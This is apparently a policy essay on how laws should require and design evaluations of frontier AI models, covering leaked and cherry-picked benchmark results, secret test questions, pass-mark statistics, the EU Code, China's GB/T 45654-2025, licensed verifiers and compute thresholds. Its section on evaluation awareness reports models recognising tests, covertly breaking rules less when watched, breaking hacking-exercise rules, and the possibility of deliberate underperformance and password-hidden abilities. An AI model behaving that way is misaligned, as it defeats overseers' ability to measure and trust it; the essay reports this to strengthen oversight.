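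The crash test case involved no deception. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one, because its structure intruded as much as 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side.

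Two of the SUVs looked the same on both sides but performed much worse on the passenger's side, so engineers couldn't have found the weakness by inspecting the structure. The RAV4 did well on both sides in an older test with a wider overlap. IIHS was unsurprised, because countries that drive on the left run that older test on the opposite side, which gives manufacturers a reason to protect both. Similarly, if several countries use different versions of an AI evaluation, developers gain less by preparing for just one of them.

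The fixed crash test still did some good. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly, and it later reported real-world benefits from the programme. A stronger driver's side protects drivers in real crashes, even if the manufacturer strengthened it only for the rating. IIHS then began testing both sides, and Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that IIHS required a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its top award from the 2018 model year.

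### Leaked questions and chosen results

OpenAI's finding that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified shows that AI tests leak, but not how much a leak changes a score. Haimes and colleagues (2024) estimated this by comparing models' scores on public questions with their scores on new questions of the same kind. Some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public ones, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). An error at the top of that range could easily put a model on the wrong side of a fixed limit.

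A test with no fixed questions can't leak in this way, but developers can still optimise for it. On Chatbot Arena, a widely used public leaderboard, users write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

Developers could also choose which results to reveal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead on such leaderboards means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half. The researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real leaderboard and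 gained an advantage even when the models were identical, so some of the gain was luck.

The same luck could let a dangerous model through a release gate. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on the simulated network has about a 38% chance of staying within the limit of two successes in ten. A developer allowed to run the full test three times and submit the run with the fewest successes would raise that chance to 76% without making the model any less dangerous. With five runs, the chance would be 91%.

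A law can address selective reporting with little extra work by requiring developers to register each run before it starts and report every one. This works best when developers can't practise on the exact test. If the test is public, a developer can rehearse on its own copy and register a run only when it expects to pass.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research programme LASR Labs and two researchers at the AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. The team collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need.

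Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

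These scores depend too much on how they are measured for a law to set a limit on them. Changing the questions could move a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. In 2025, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence of unprompted recognition. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. But models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, and Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses recognition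 that a model never puts into words. So if a model doesn't mention being tested, a regulator can't take that as evidence that it didn't notice.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence about behaviour. Training OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking cut the rate in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But models broke rules covertly less often when they were aware of being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Other groups have directly changed models' internal signals for test awareness and seen their safety-related behaviour shift. Li and colleagues list Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 among this work.

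Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, so officials can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The model may behave well because it is being watched, or break rules because a simulated attack harms nobody. The AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested broke the rules of hacking exercises, which fits the second possibility but doesn't establish why they did so.

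Evaluation awareness most weakens propensity tests and capability tests that find no dangerous capability. It has little effect on a positive capability result, because the model has shown the skill whether or not it recognised the test. For propensities, many varied scenarios are better than a few elaborate ones. If a model failed to recognise one scenario in twenty as a test, and behaved there as it would in real use, a set of 60 scenarios would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that it failed to recognise. This assumes that these failures are independent, but scenarios written by the same author may contain the same clues that they are tests.

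### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation to compare public tests with secret ones, since nobody can run two copies of the real AI industry. It has six invented developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 simulated months. In one version, language models act as the developers' strategy teams and divide each developer's budget among research, safety and product work. In a cheaper version, fixed rules make these decisions.

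The simulated regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish warnings, require disclosures, order audits and impose sanctions, but its audits can't block a release. The simulation shows very little about how developers respond to these measures. The language models playing the developers can detect the measures only through their effects, such as a 15% drop in research efficiency for three months because of an audit. The researchers programmed the fixed rules so that a developer moves two percentage points of its budget from research to safety for each recent measure against it, up to six points. When the researchers removed the regulator or certain other parts of the market, the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction between runs, and they drew no conclusion.

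Their main result came from comparing a market in which all 13 tests were public with one in which the scored questions were secret. When language models played the developers, secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction on ten tests and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three in all ten pairs of runs. In the clinical test, the secret questions gave more credit for general reasoning, where the developers were strong, and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose, although the models were no more useful to medical customers.

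The researchers chose by hand how the secret questions would differ from the public ones, and this choice largely determined which tests got worse. In the rule-based version, over 90% of the effect came from scoring the same abilities differently, and the abilities themselves hardly changed. The simulation is therefore not good evidence that secrecy would make real developers build safer models. It does show a mistake that a regulator could make, because a test may become less valid if its secret questions reward a different mix of skills from the one the regulator announced. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses and don't claim that it predicts real markets. The simulation also leaves out developers' own safety tests and any authority that must approve a product before sale, so it is especially weak evidence about release gates.

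### Secret questions under a published standard

A developer can reasonably expect to know what the law requires before it spends heavily on training a model. If officials block the model, the developer also needs enough information to challenge a faulty test. But it doesn't need the test questions in advance. Candidates for a driving test know the rules of the road and what counts as a serious fault, but they usually don't know the exact route.

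A regulator could divide a network attack test in the same way. It would publish the danger it is testing for, the general type of network, the tools and token allowance, the scoring rule and the consequences of each result. It would keep the particular network and its weak points secret and change them regularly. Since these tests soon become too easy for the strongest models anyway, the regulator could publish each network after retiring it, so that developers could practise on it and outsiders could look for mistakes.

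Secret tests can still contain mistakes, as FrontierMath did, and secrecy makes those mistakes harder to find while a test is in use. Specialists with no stake in the result should check a secret test before its first use. A ban that nobody can properly challenge would be hard to defend, so a developer whose model fails should be able to see the relevant tasks in confidence, contest them, and have the model retested on different ones. The regulator would then have to retire the tasks it revealed, which costs money.

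A test is also hard to keep secret, because when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can usually record every question. To keep the questions secret, the regulator would need a version of the model that it can run itself, or an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep or study the records. Without either, it should assume that each question stays secret only until its first use.

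Publishing the whole test is reasonable when the only practical way to improve the score is to reduce the danger. The driver's side crash test came close to meeting this condition for drivers. Few AI safety tests do, because a developer can often raise the score by fixing only the problems tested. For a test with legal consequences, the best compromise is to publish the standard but use questions that are secret and change over time. A secret pass mark would be much harder to justify, because developers can't aim to meet a limit they don't know.

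### Surprise tests and checks after release

In 2015, the ICCT called for compliance tests on randomly selected production cars, which would make it harder for a manufacturer to pass by preparing a special vehicle. An AI regulator could similarly buy ordinary access to a model and, without telling the developer, test whether the safeguards work for real customers and whether the public version matches the one the developer submitted. An ordinary account is much less useful for measuring a model's full ability, because the safeguards restrict what the model does.

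A surprise test also has to look real to the model. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI researchers, who take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. Such tests should be harder to recognise than invented scenarios, but they use people's private conversations and will rarely contain an opportunity for serious sabotage.

Checks after release can reveal problems that a test before release missed. New cars in the EU have carried fuel meters since 2021, and the law also requires national authorities to test cars already on the road, according to the European Commission. *Can Plug-in Hybrids Deliver the Promised CO2 Reductions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used meter data from 457,303 plug-in hybrids and found average emissions of 138 grams per kilometre, three times the official figure of 46. A newer ICCT study of about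 8 million cars of all types found that plug-in hybrids emit five times their official values, according to newmobility.news' *icct phevs emit 5 times more co2 in real world conditions* (2026). Emissions depend heavily on how often owners drive on electricity, which testers in a laboratory can only assume.

A developer could similarly report how often its model breaks rules in tests and in a sample of real use. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that the ICCT's Peter Mock wanted a legal limit on the gap between laboratory and road results. An AI regulator could order new tests when the gap between a model's two rates grew too large. This would work best for fairly common failures that monitoring software can detect. It would work badly for models that people download and run privately, because the developer can't see what those models do.

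When a fuel-use test is wrong, the excess carbon dioxide builds up over years, so regulators can find the error and correct the test while most of the harm is still avoidable. But if a test misses an AI model's ability to help someone start a pandemic, a single incident may do the harm before regulators can correct the test. For dangers like that, officials should use evidence from after release to improve the next test, but they can't rely on it to make up for a weak test before release.

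## Who should write the required tests, and in how much detail?

Legislators should name the dangers and give an agency the power to order tests for them. The agency should write a few common tests and replace them as models improve. Developers and outside evaluators should design the open-ended testing that no official could specify in advance. This is a compromise between four ways of writing the duty, each with serious weaknesses on its own.

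### Four forms of rule

A legislature that worries about AI attacks on company networks could write its duty in any of these forms:

| Form of rule | Example | Who chooses the method | When it suits a fast-changing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Run the model 30 times against a network that the regulator supplies | The regulator | When one test tracks the danger and officials can replace it quickly |
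| Required outcome | Ensure that nobody can take over a company network with the model's help | The developer | When officials can measure the outcome before serious harm occurs |
| Required process | Identify cyber risks, test for them with state-of-the-art methods, and record and act on the results | The developer, under a procedure that officials can inspect | When methods change faster than rules and developers are competent and willing |
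| Public goal with licensed verifiers | Satisfy a licensed verifier that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is adequately low | The verifier | When several competent verifiers exist and the government can tell which ones do good work |

Officials have to measure the outcome even under an outcome rule, which looks the most flexible because a developer can meet it in any way it likes. Europe limited carmakers' carbon dioxide emissions and left the engineering to them, but it had to write a driving cycle to measure those emissions, and carmakers learned to do well on it. If the required outcome is that nobody uses a model to cripple a power grid, officials can either wait for an attack or find a test that predicts one. So for catastrophic dangers, an outcome rule still leaves open the question of who writes the test.

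### The case for regulating the process

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for requiring a process. It uses "guardrails" for rules that fix either the method or the result. It prefers "leashes", rules that make a company manage its own risks and keep people watching the technology at every stage.

One argument against fixed rules for AI is that they have to generalise, so they work best for a stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in design, training data and use, they keep changing, and regulators know less about them than developers do. A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it was written to address. For example, a ban on using race as a variable wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by race using postcodes as a proxy, and it might prevent developers from checking whether the model does so.

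Coglianese and Crum allow an exception for narrow tasks such as braking, where a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes. They think such tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models because they have so many uses.

That exception may cover more than they suggest. A cyber mandate can be limited to testing whether a handful of models can break into a certain kind of network, which is much more like testing brakes than testing every use of a model would be. Their point about rapid change is harder to answer, because a brake test can stay useful for decades, while the AI Security Institute's hardest network was too easy for the best model the first time the institute used it. Rapid change is a good reason to keep named tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to stop an agency from writing tests it can replace.

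A required process also depends on people doing it well. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its human overseer was allegedly watching television on her phone. Officials can easily confirm that a company has appointed someone to oversee its risks, but it is harder to check whether that person is paying attention.

American agencies have shown similar restraint. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that calls for documented test sets and metrics but doesn't define how much testing is enough. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the use of AI evidence in its decisions sets no fixed performance thresholds. The agency instead judges whether the evidence is credible for a stated use. That approach would work well for required AI evaluations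 too, because a developer that claims its model is too weak to attack networks would need evidence for that particular claim.

### What the European Code fixes

The European Commission's Code of Practice is the most detailed process rule for frontier models. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result isn't produced by a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. But it doesn't specify a number of attempts, confidence level or margin of error, so one developer could run a network attack ten times and another a hundred, and both could claim their testing was rigorous.

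The elicitation rules are more demanding. Testers must match the abilities of likely attackers and minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it the tools, such as a web browser, that it will have in planned products. The duty to match attackers becomes stricter as attackers improve, without anyone amending the text. But officials can't prove a breach unless they know what attackers can currently do. They also need developers to explain their methods, which five of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison did not do.

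Appendix 3 is unusually concrete about staff. It lists three indications that an evaluator is qualified:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field.

The team must also have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score. Qualified people can still run a weak test, but officials can check qualifications and budgets much more easily than test quality.

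A developer must use independent external evaluators unless it can't find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. If it finds none, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some exception is reasonable because evaluators are scarce. But a developer could offer unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable applied, so the AI Office would need to see the terms.

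The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares its new model with a reference model for each danger separately. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The Code allows small increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

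This saves work on minor variants, such as a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. However, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer only needs to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Officials also learn little from the benchmark comparison if the benchmark is saturated. The Code reduces this problem by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for measurement error. A simple addition would be to disregard any benchmark on which the reference model scores close to the maximum.

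Developers also have to define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation. The Code lets a developer revise its framework later if it records what changed and why, and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. This makes it harder to move a threshold quietly, but CSET (2025) goes a little too far in arguing that the requirement to define risk levels in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release.

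### What the Chinese standard fixes

China has set numerical requirements for much of what the European Code leaves open. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process for public AI services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

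An assessor first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to invading privacy, and updates it at least monthly. The main test uses at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. People check the answers, and at least 90% must be free of all the listed risks. Software also checks the answers to at least 1,000 random questions, and the model must reach 90% there too.

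The standard also tests refusals. The assessor draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Using both sets is a good idea, whatever one thinks of the censorship the test serves, because a model can't pass by refusing everything.

The question bank has a weakness, though. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the assessor can assign the remaining 870 to any of the risks, including those the model handles best.

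The pass mark also applies to all the risk categories combined. A category with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 supplies about 25 of the 1,000 questions in the sample. A model could give unacceptable answers to every sampled question in four such categories, about 100 in all, and still have roughly an even chance of passing if its other answers were fine. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for each category.

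### What a pass mark has to specify

The State Administration for Market Regulation's test method includes no margin for chance and no limit on retests. Suppose that 89% of a model's answers to questions of this kind are acceptable, slightly below the required 90%. On a random sample of 1,000, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point, so the model would pass about one time in six.

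| Model's true rate | Chance of passing once | Chance of passing at least once in five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 13% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |
| 91% | 88% | Over 99% |

These figures are for only one of the two 90% checks, and they are calculated as if each question were drawn independently from a very large bank. If the human and software checks used separate samples and judged answers identically, the 89% model would pass both only about 3% of the time. With the smallest permitted bank, a sample of 1,000 would include half the questions, and a model that gave acceptable answers to exactly 89% of the questions in the bank would pass a single check about 9% of the time.

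To guard against luck, a regulator can set the required score above the rate it considers unacceptable. If *p*₀ is that rate and *n* is the number of questions, a borderline model will pass only about 5% of the time when the required score is

*p*₀ + 1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For a rate of 90% and 1,000 questions, this sets the pass mark at 916 acceptable answers instead of 900. If the developer may take the best of five attempts, the pass mark has to rise to 922 to give the same protection.

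But a higher mark also fails more good models. A model with a true rate of 92% would miss the mark of 916 about 30% of the time. To keep both kinds of error at 5%, the regulator needs a larger sample. If *p*₁ is the rate at which a model should reliably pass, the number of questions is roughly

*n* = [1.645 × (√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

Distinguishing a model that scores 90% from one that scores 92% takes about 2,200 questions, more than the smallest question bank the Chinese standard permits. Distinguishing 90% from 91% takes about 9,300.

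The best way to handle retests is to combine their results. If the 89% model takes the test five times and the regulator counts all 5,000 answers together, the model's chance of reaching 90% falls to about 1%. Extra attempts then make the measurement more accurate instead of giving the developer more chances at a lucky score. If the developer changes the model between tests, the old answers no longer describe it, so the regulator should start a new count with fresh questions.

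A rule that uses a pass mark therefore needs to state:

- the rate that is unacceptable, and how often the regulator is willing to pass a model at that rate by mistake;
- the number of questions, both in total and for each danger;
- the required score, including the margin;
- when a changed model counts as new, and how to combine repeated attempts on the same one.

Chance matters even more when testers can make only a few attempts. A model that fails all ten network attacks it tries could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need to see 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5%.

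### Testing orders for chemicals and pesticides

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make a manufacturer test a chemical without a new statute each time. But at first the EPA generally had to write a full regulation, after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it. It often lacked that evidence because nobody had tested the chemical. By the mid-2000s, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when it began its reviews in 1979.

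In 2016, Congress let the EPA issue testing orders directly. An order names the chemical, the test methods and the deadline. The EPA has to explain why it needs the information and, where relevant, why it chose an order over a regulation. It must also review the prescribed methods at least once a year and revise them if necessary.

Companies can challenge these orders. In 2024, a federal appeals court threw out an order to test whether the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane harms birds' reproduction, because the EPA hadn't adequately justified it. An AI agency would also need to document its reasons well. But its law shouldn't repeat the mistake of 1976 by making officials show that a model is probably dangerous before they can order a test.

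Pesticide law goes further by requiring companies to register a product before selling it. EPA regulations list the studies a company must submit for each type of use, so a product for food crops needs more studies than one that never comes near food. Separate guidelines describe how to carry out each study, and the EPA can update the guidelines without rewriting the regulations. If new concerns arise about a product already on sale, the EPA can issue a "data call-in" for more studies. The company then has 90 days to show that it is arranging them, and the EPA can suspend the registration if it doesn't.

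The EPA also drops tests that have stopped being useful. In 2016, it said it would generally waive a lethal-dose skin test on animals for pesticide formulations, after reviewing past results and finding that the test added little. An AI regulator will need the same power to retire saturated tests.

The useful part of this model is its division into layers, in which the statute grants the power to require tests, a regulation lists the subjects to test, and guidelines set out the methods. But an AI agency would have to work much faster. A chemical stays the same after its test, and laboratories may spend years validating a method that then lasts for decades. If an AI agency took three years to validate a simulated network, the strongest models would make the network obsolete long before the agency finished.

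### Letting licensed verifiers choose the methods

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose letting competing private regulators choose the methods. They say governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, which they call a technical deficit. They add that when governments hand this work to industry, private groups make choices about values that the public should control, which they call a democratic deficit.

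Under their scheme, the government sets the required outcome and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, and the government audits the results. The regulators have a commercial reason to invent better ways of checking AI systems, perhaps by using AI. They could also work in several countries, and governments could recognise one another's approvals.

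Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, explains why competition between private regulators shouldn't lower standards. A regulator that misses the government's targets loses its licence, so regulators have to win customers in other ways, such as through cost and convenience.

This depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraudulent transactions, illegal content online and accidents involving self-driving cars. These happen often enough for officials to compare private regulators, but AI catastrophes are rare. If a private regulator oversees five developers for four years without a catastrophe, that record is still compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14% for each developer.

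The same problem affects the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license independent verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, praises the bill for setting one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", without fixing a test method in statute. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. But if a catastrophe is the first sign that a verifier has failed, revoking its licence would come too late to prevent the harm.

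The government could instead test the verifiers. American medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the test's organiser already knows. Similarly, researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless a prompt contains a particular password. The government could give each verifier several such models, mixed with harmless ones, and count how many hidden abilities it found. This would help estimate how often tests detect dangerous abilities, which nobody can currently measure. The estimate would be rough, because an ability that researchers have hidden may be easier or harder to find than one that a model has hidden by itself.

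How the government pays verifiers matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market of private regulators and AI companies. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators looked. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found. The model assumes that the government can force every company to use at least one regulator. The paper doesn't settle whether the regulators would be established firms or new ones started by former staff of AI companies.

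Verifiers shouldn't decide how much danger the public has to accept. If a statute requires only "adequate" mitigation, two verifiers could reasonably choose very different levels of risk, and the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark want to fix would return. A public body needs to define "adequate" in enough detail for verifiers to apply it consistently.

California's SB 813 would create one such body. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood at a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI auditors and review them at least once a year. Outside experts could propose standards. Two members would come from AI businesses and one each from academia, civil society and labour. The other two would be the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board,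 or their representatives. Only the academic would need experience in AI safety research. The commission could consult specialists, but it is better suited to setting goals than to designing simulated networks, and a yearly review would be too slow for a network attack test.

### Who should write which part

| Author | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Best part to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
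| Legislature | Little technical knowledge, but experience in weighing public interests | Often years | Voters | The dangers, the acceptable risk and the power to order tests |
| Agency | Good if it employs skilled testers | Weeks by order, often years by regulation | Courts, the legislature and public comment | Common tests, scoring rules and replacements |
| Standards body | Often deep, much of it from companies | Usually years | Weak | Definitions, record formats and statistical methods |
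| Licensed verifier | Potentially the most current | Days or weeks | The licensing authority | Open-ended tests fitted to a particular model |

Standards bodies are the usual choice when governments lack expertise, but they often rely on the companies that will have to comply. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. These companies know how the systems work, but they also benefit from a test they can pass. Standards bodies can also be slow. The European ones missed an April 2025 deadline for technical standards under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Standards bodies should therefore write the parts that will stay useful for years, such as a common format for test logs.

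An agency is best placed to write the common tests because it can move faster than a legislature and has to justify its decisions in ways that a private verifier doesn't. But it needs people who know how to build the tests. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire them, although the set-up error in the AI Security Institute's hardest network shows that even a skilled team needs outside reviewers. An agency without such staff should start by requiring developers to report their own tests in a common format, and prescribe a test only once it has people who can maintain it.

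### A specimen clause

The clause below applies this division to network attacks. It would be part of a regulation issued under a statute that names cyberattacks as a danger. It requires a test and a report but sets no pass mark.

> 1. The developer of a covered model must give the regulator access to the model for the current network attack test. The regulator publishes the test's general design, scoring rule and resource limits in a schedule, and keeps the particular network secret while it is in use.
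> 2. The regulator tests the version with the fewest safeguards, using the developer's best tools and prompts as well as its own. It makes at least 30 attempts, each with a budget at least as large as the regulator expects a capable attacker to spend.
> 3. The regulator reports every attempt, including its cost, its duration and how far the model got. It may exclude an attempt only for a technical fault, and must show the result with and without that attempt.
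> 4. Repeated attempts on the same version count towards one total. A materially changed version needs a new test, on a network its developer has not seen.
> 5. The developer must also investigate ways the model could assist cyberattacks that the test does not cover. It may choose the methods, but must report them with its assumptions and results.
> 6. The regulator must review the test every six months, and whenever a model succeeds in more than 80% of attempts. It may replace the test by order after publishing its reasons and allowing 15 business days for comment. In an emergency it may replace the test immediately, but that order lapses after six months unless the regulator has consulted on it.
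> 7. A developer may ask an independent panel to examine a disputed test in confidence. If the panel finds a fault that could have changed the result, the regulator must repeat the test.
> 8. A developer may not present a model's failure to complete the attack as proof that the model is safe.

The 30 attempts are a compromise between certainty and cost. If a model fails all of them, its true success rate is probably below 10%, which is informative but far from reassuring. The median cost of a successful attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest network was $168 to $429, so at that rate the computing for 30 attempts would cost roughly $5,000 to $13,000. Failed attempts could cost more if the model keeps running until its budget runs out.

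Developers would probably dispute the attacker's budget most often, because a larger budget gives the model more chances to succeed. The regulator should therefore publish and explain its estimate in the schedule, so that security experts can compare it with the attacks they see. The 80% trigger leads to a review rather than automatic replacement, because an easy test can still correctly warn about a smaller model that is catching up.

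A regulator without enough testers could pay licensed verifiers to carry out the attempts. The verifiers would have to use the regulator's network and scoring rule so that officials could still compare different developers' models. They could use their own methods for the wider investigation in paragraph 5, where a team with different ideas is more likely to find something the developer missed.

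## Which models must be tested, when, and what follows from the result?

The sample clause for network attacks applies to "a covered model" but does not define that term, set a date for the first test, or attach a penalty to a bad result. Most laws cover models trained with a lot of compute and place the main check just before release. A compute threshold misses efficiently trained models, and a check just before release comes too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company, as OpenAI found in 2026.

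### Training compute

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher.

By a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to meet the EU's trigger but not California's. DeepSeek-V3, released the same year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10^24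 operations, too few for either trigger, although DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most of the benchmarks it compared.

Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, officials can check it against spending on chips and cloud services, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. The threshold would then miss efficient models that can do serious damage, while covering more and more large models that are no longer exceptional.

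How much this matters depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. A harmless model above the EU's threshold has to undergo some testing, while under the Sanders–Casar bill it could not go ahead until the review process was running.

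### Revenue, users and ability

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold protects small firms, but it would also miss a start-up that raised billions, trained a very capable model in secret and sold nothing. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft bill closes this gap by also covering developers of very large models if they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

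The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, uses both training cost and revenue to determine which systems it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the computing used to train a system must cost over $100 million, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before. If "system" means a single model, the bill would not cover a new model during its first year on sale.

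Basing a testing requirement on a model's number of users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation. It works poorly for biological weapons, where one user is enough to cause harm, and it misses every model that only the developer's staff can use.

A model's measured ability tracks the danger most closely. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as biosafety levels already do for laboratories. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Using measured ability to decide which models must be tested is circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

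| Type of model | Compute | Revenue | Users | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's flagship, on sale | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| The same model before release | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches, if the company tests early |
| Efficient small model with strong hacking ability | Misses | Depends on the company | Depends on popularity | Catches, if somebody tests it |
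| Start-up's secret large model | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches, if somebody tests it |
| Popular chatbot with weak abilities | Misses | Depends on the company | Catches | Misses |

The best approach is to use compute or research spending to determine which developers must run a cheap first set of tests, then use the results to determine how much more testing is required. An agency also needs the power to add a model by order, because some efficient model will eventually fall below any threshold a legislature sets.

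### Modified and downloadable models

Adapting an existing model may take very little compute. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so this threshold excludes the modification that matters most for misuse. SB 53 instead adds the compute from a developer's later training to that of the original model. This covers more companies that modify models, but could make a small firm responsible for a very large model it only adjusted.

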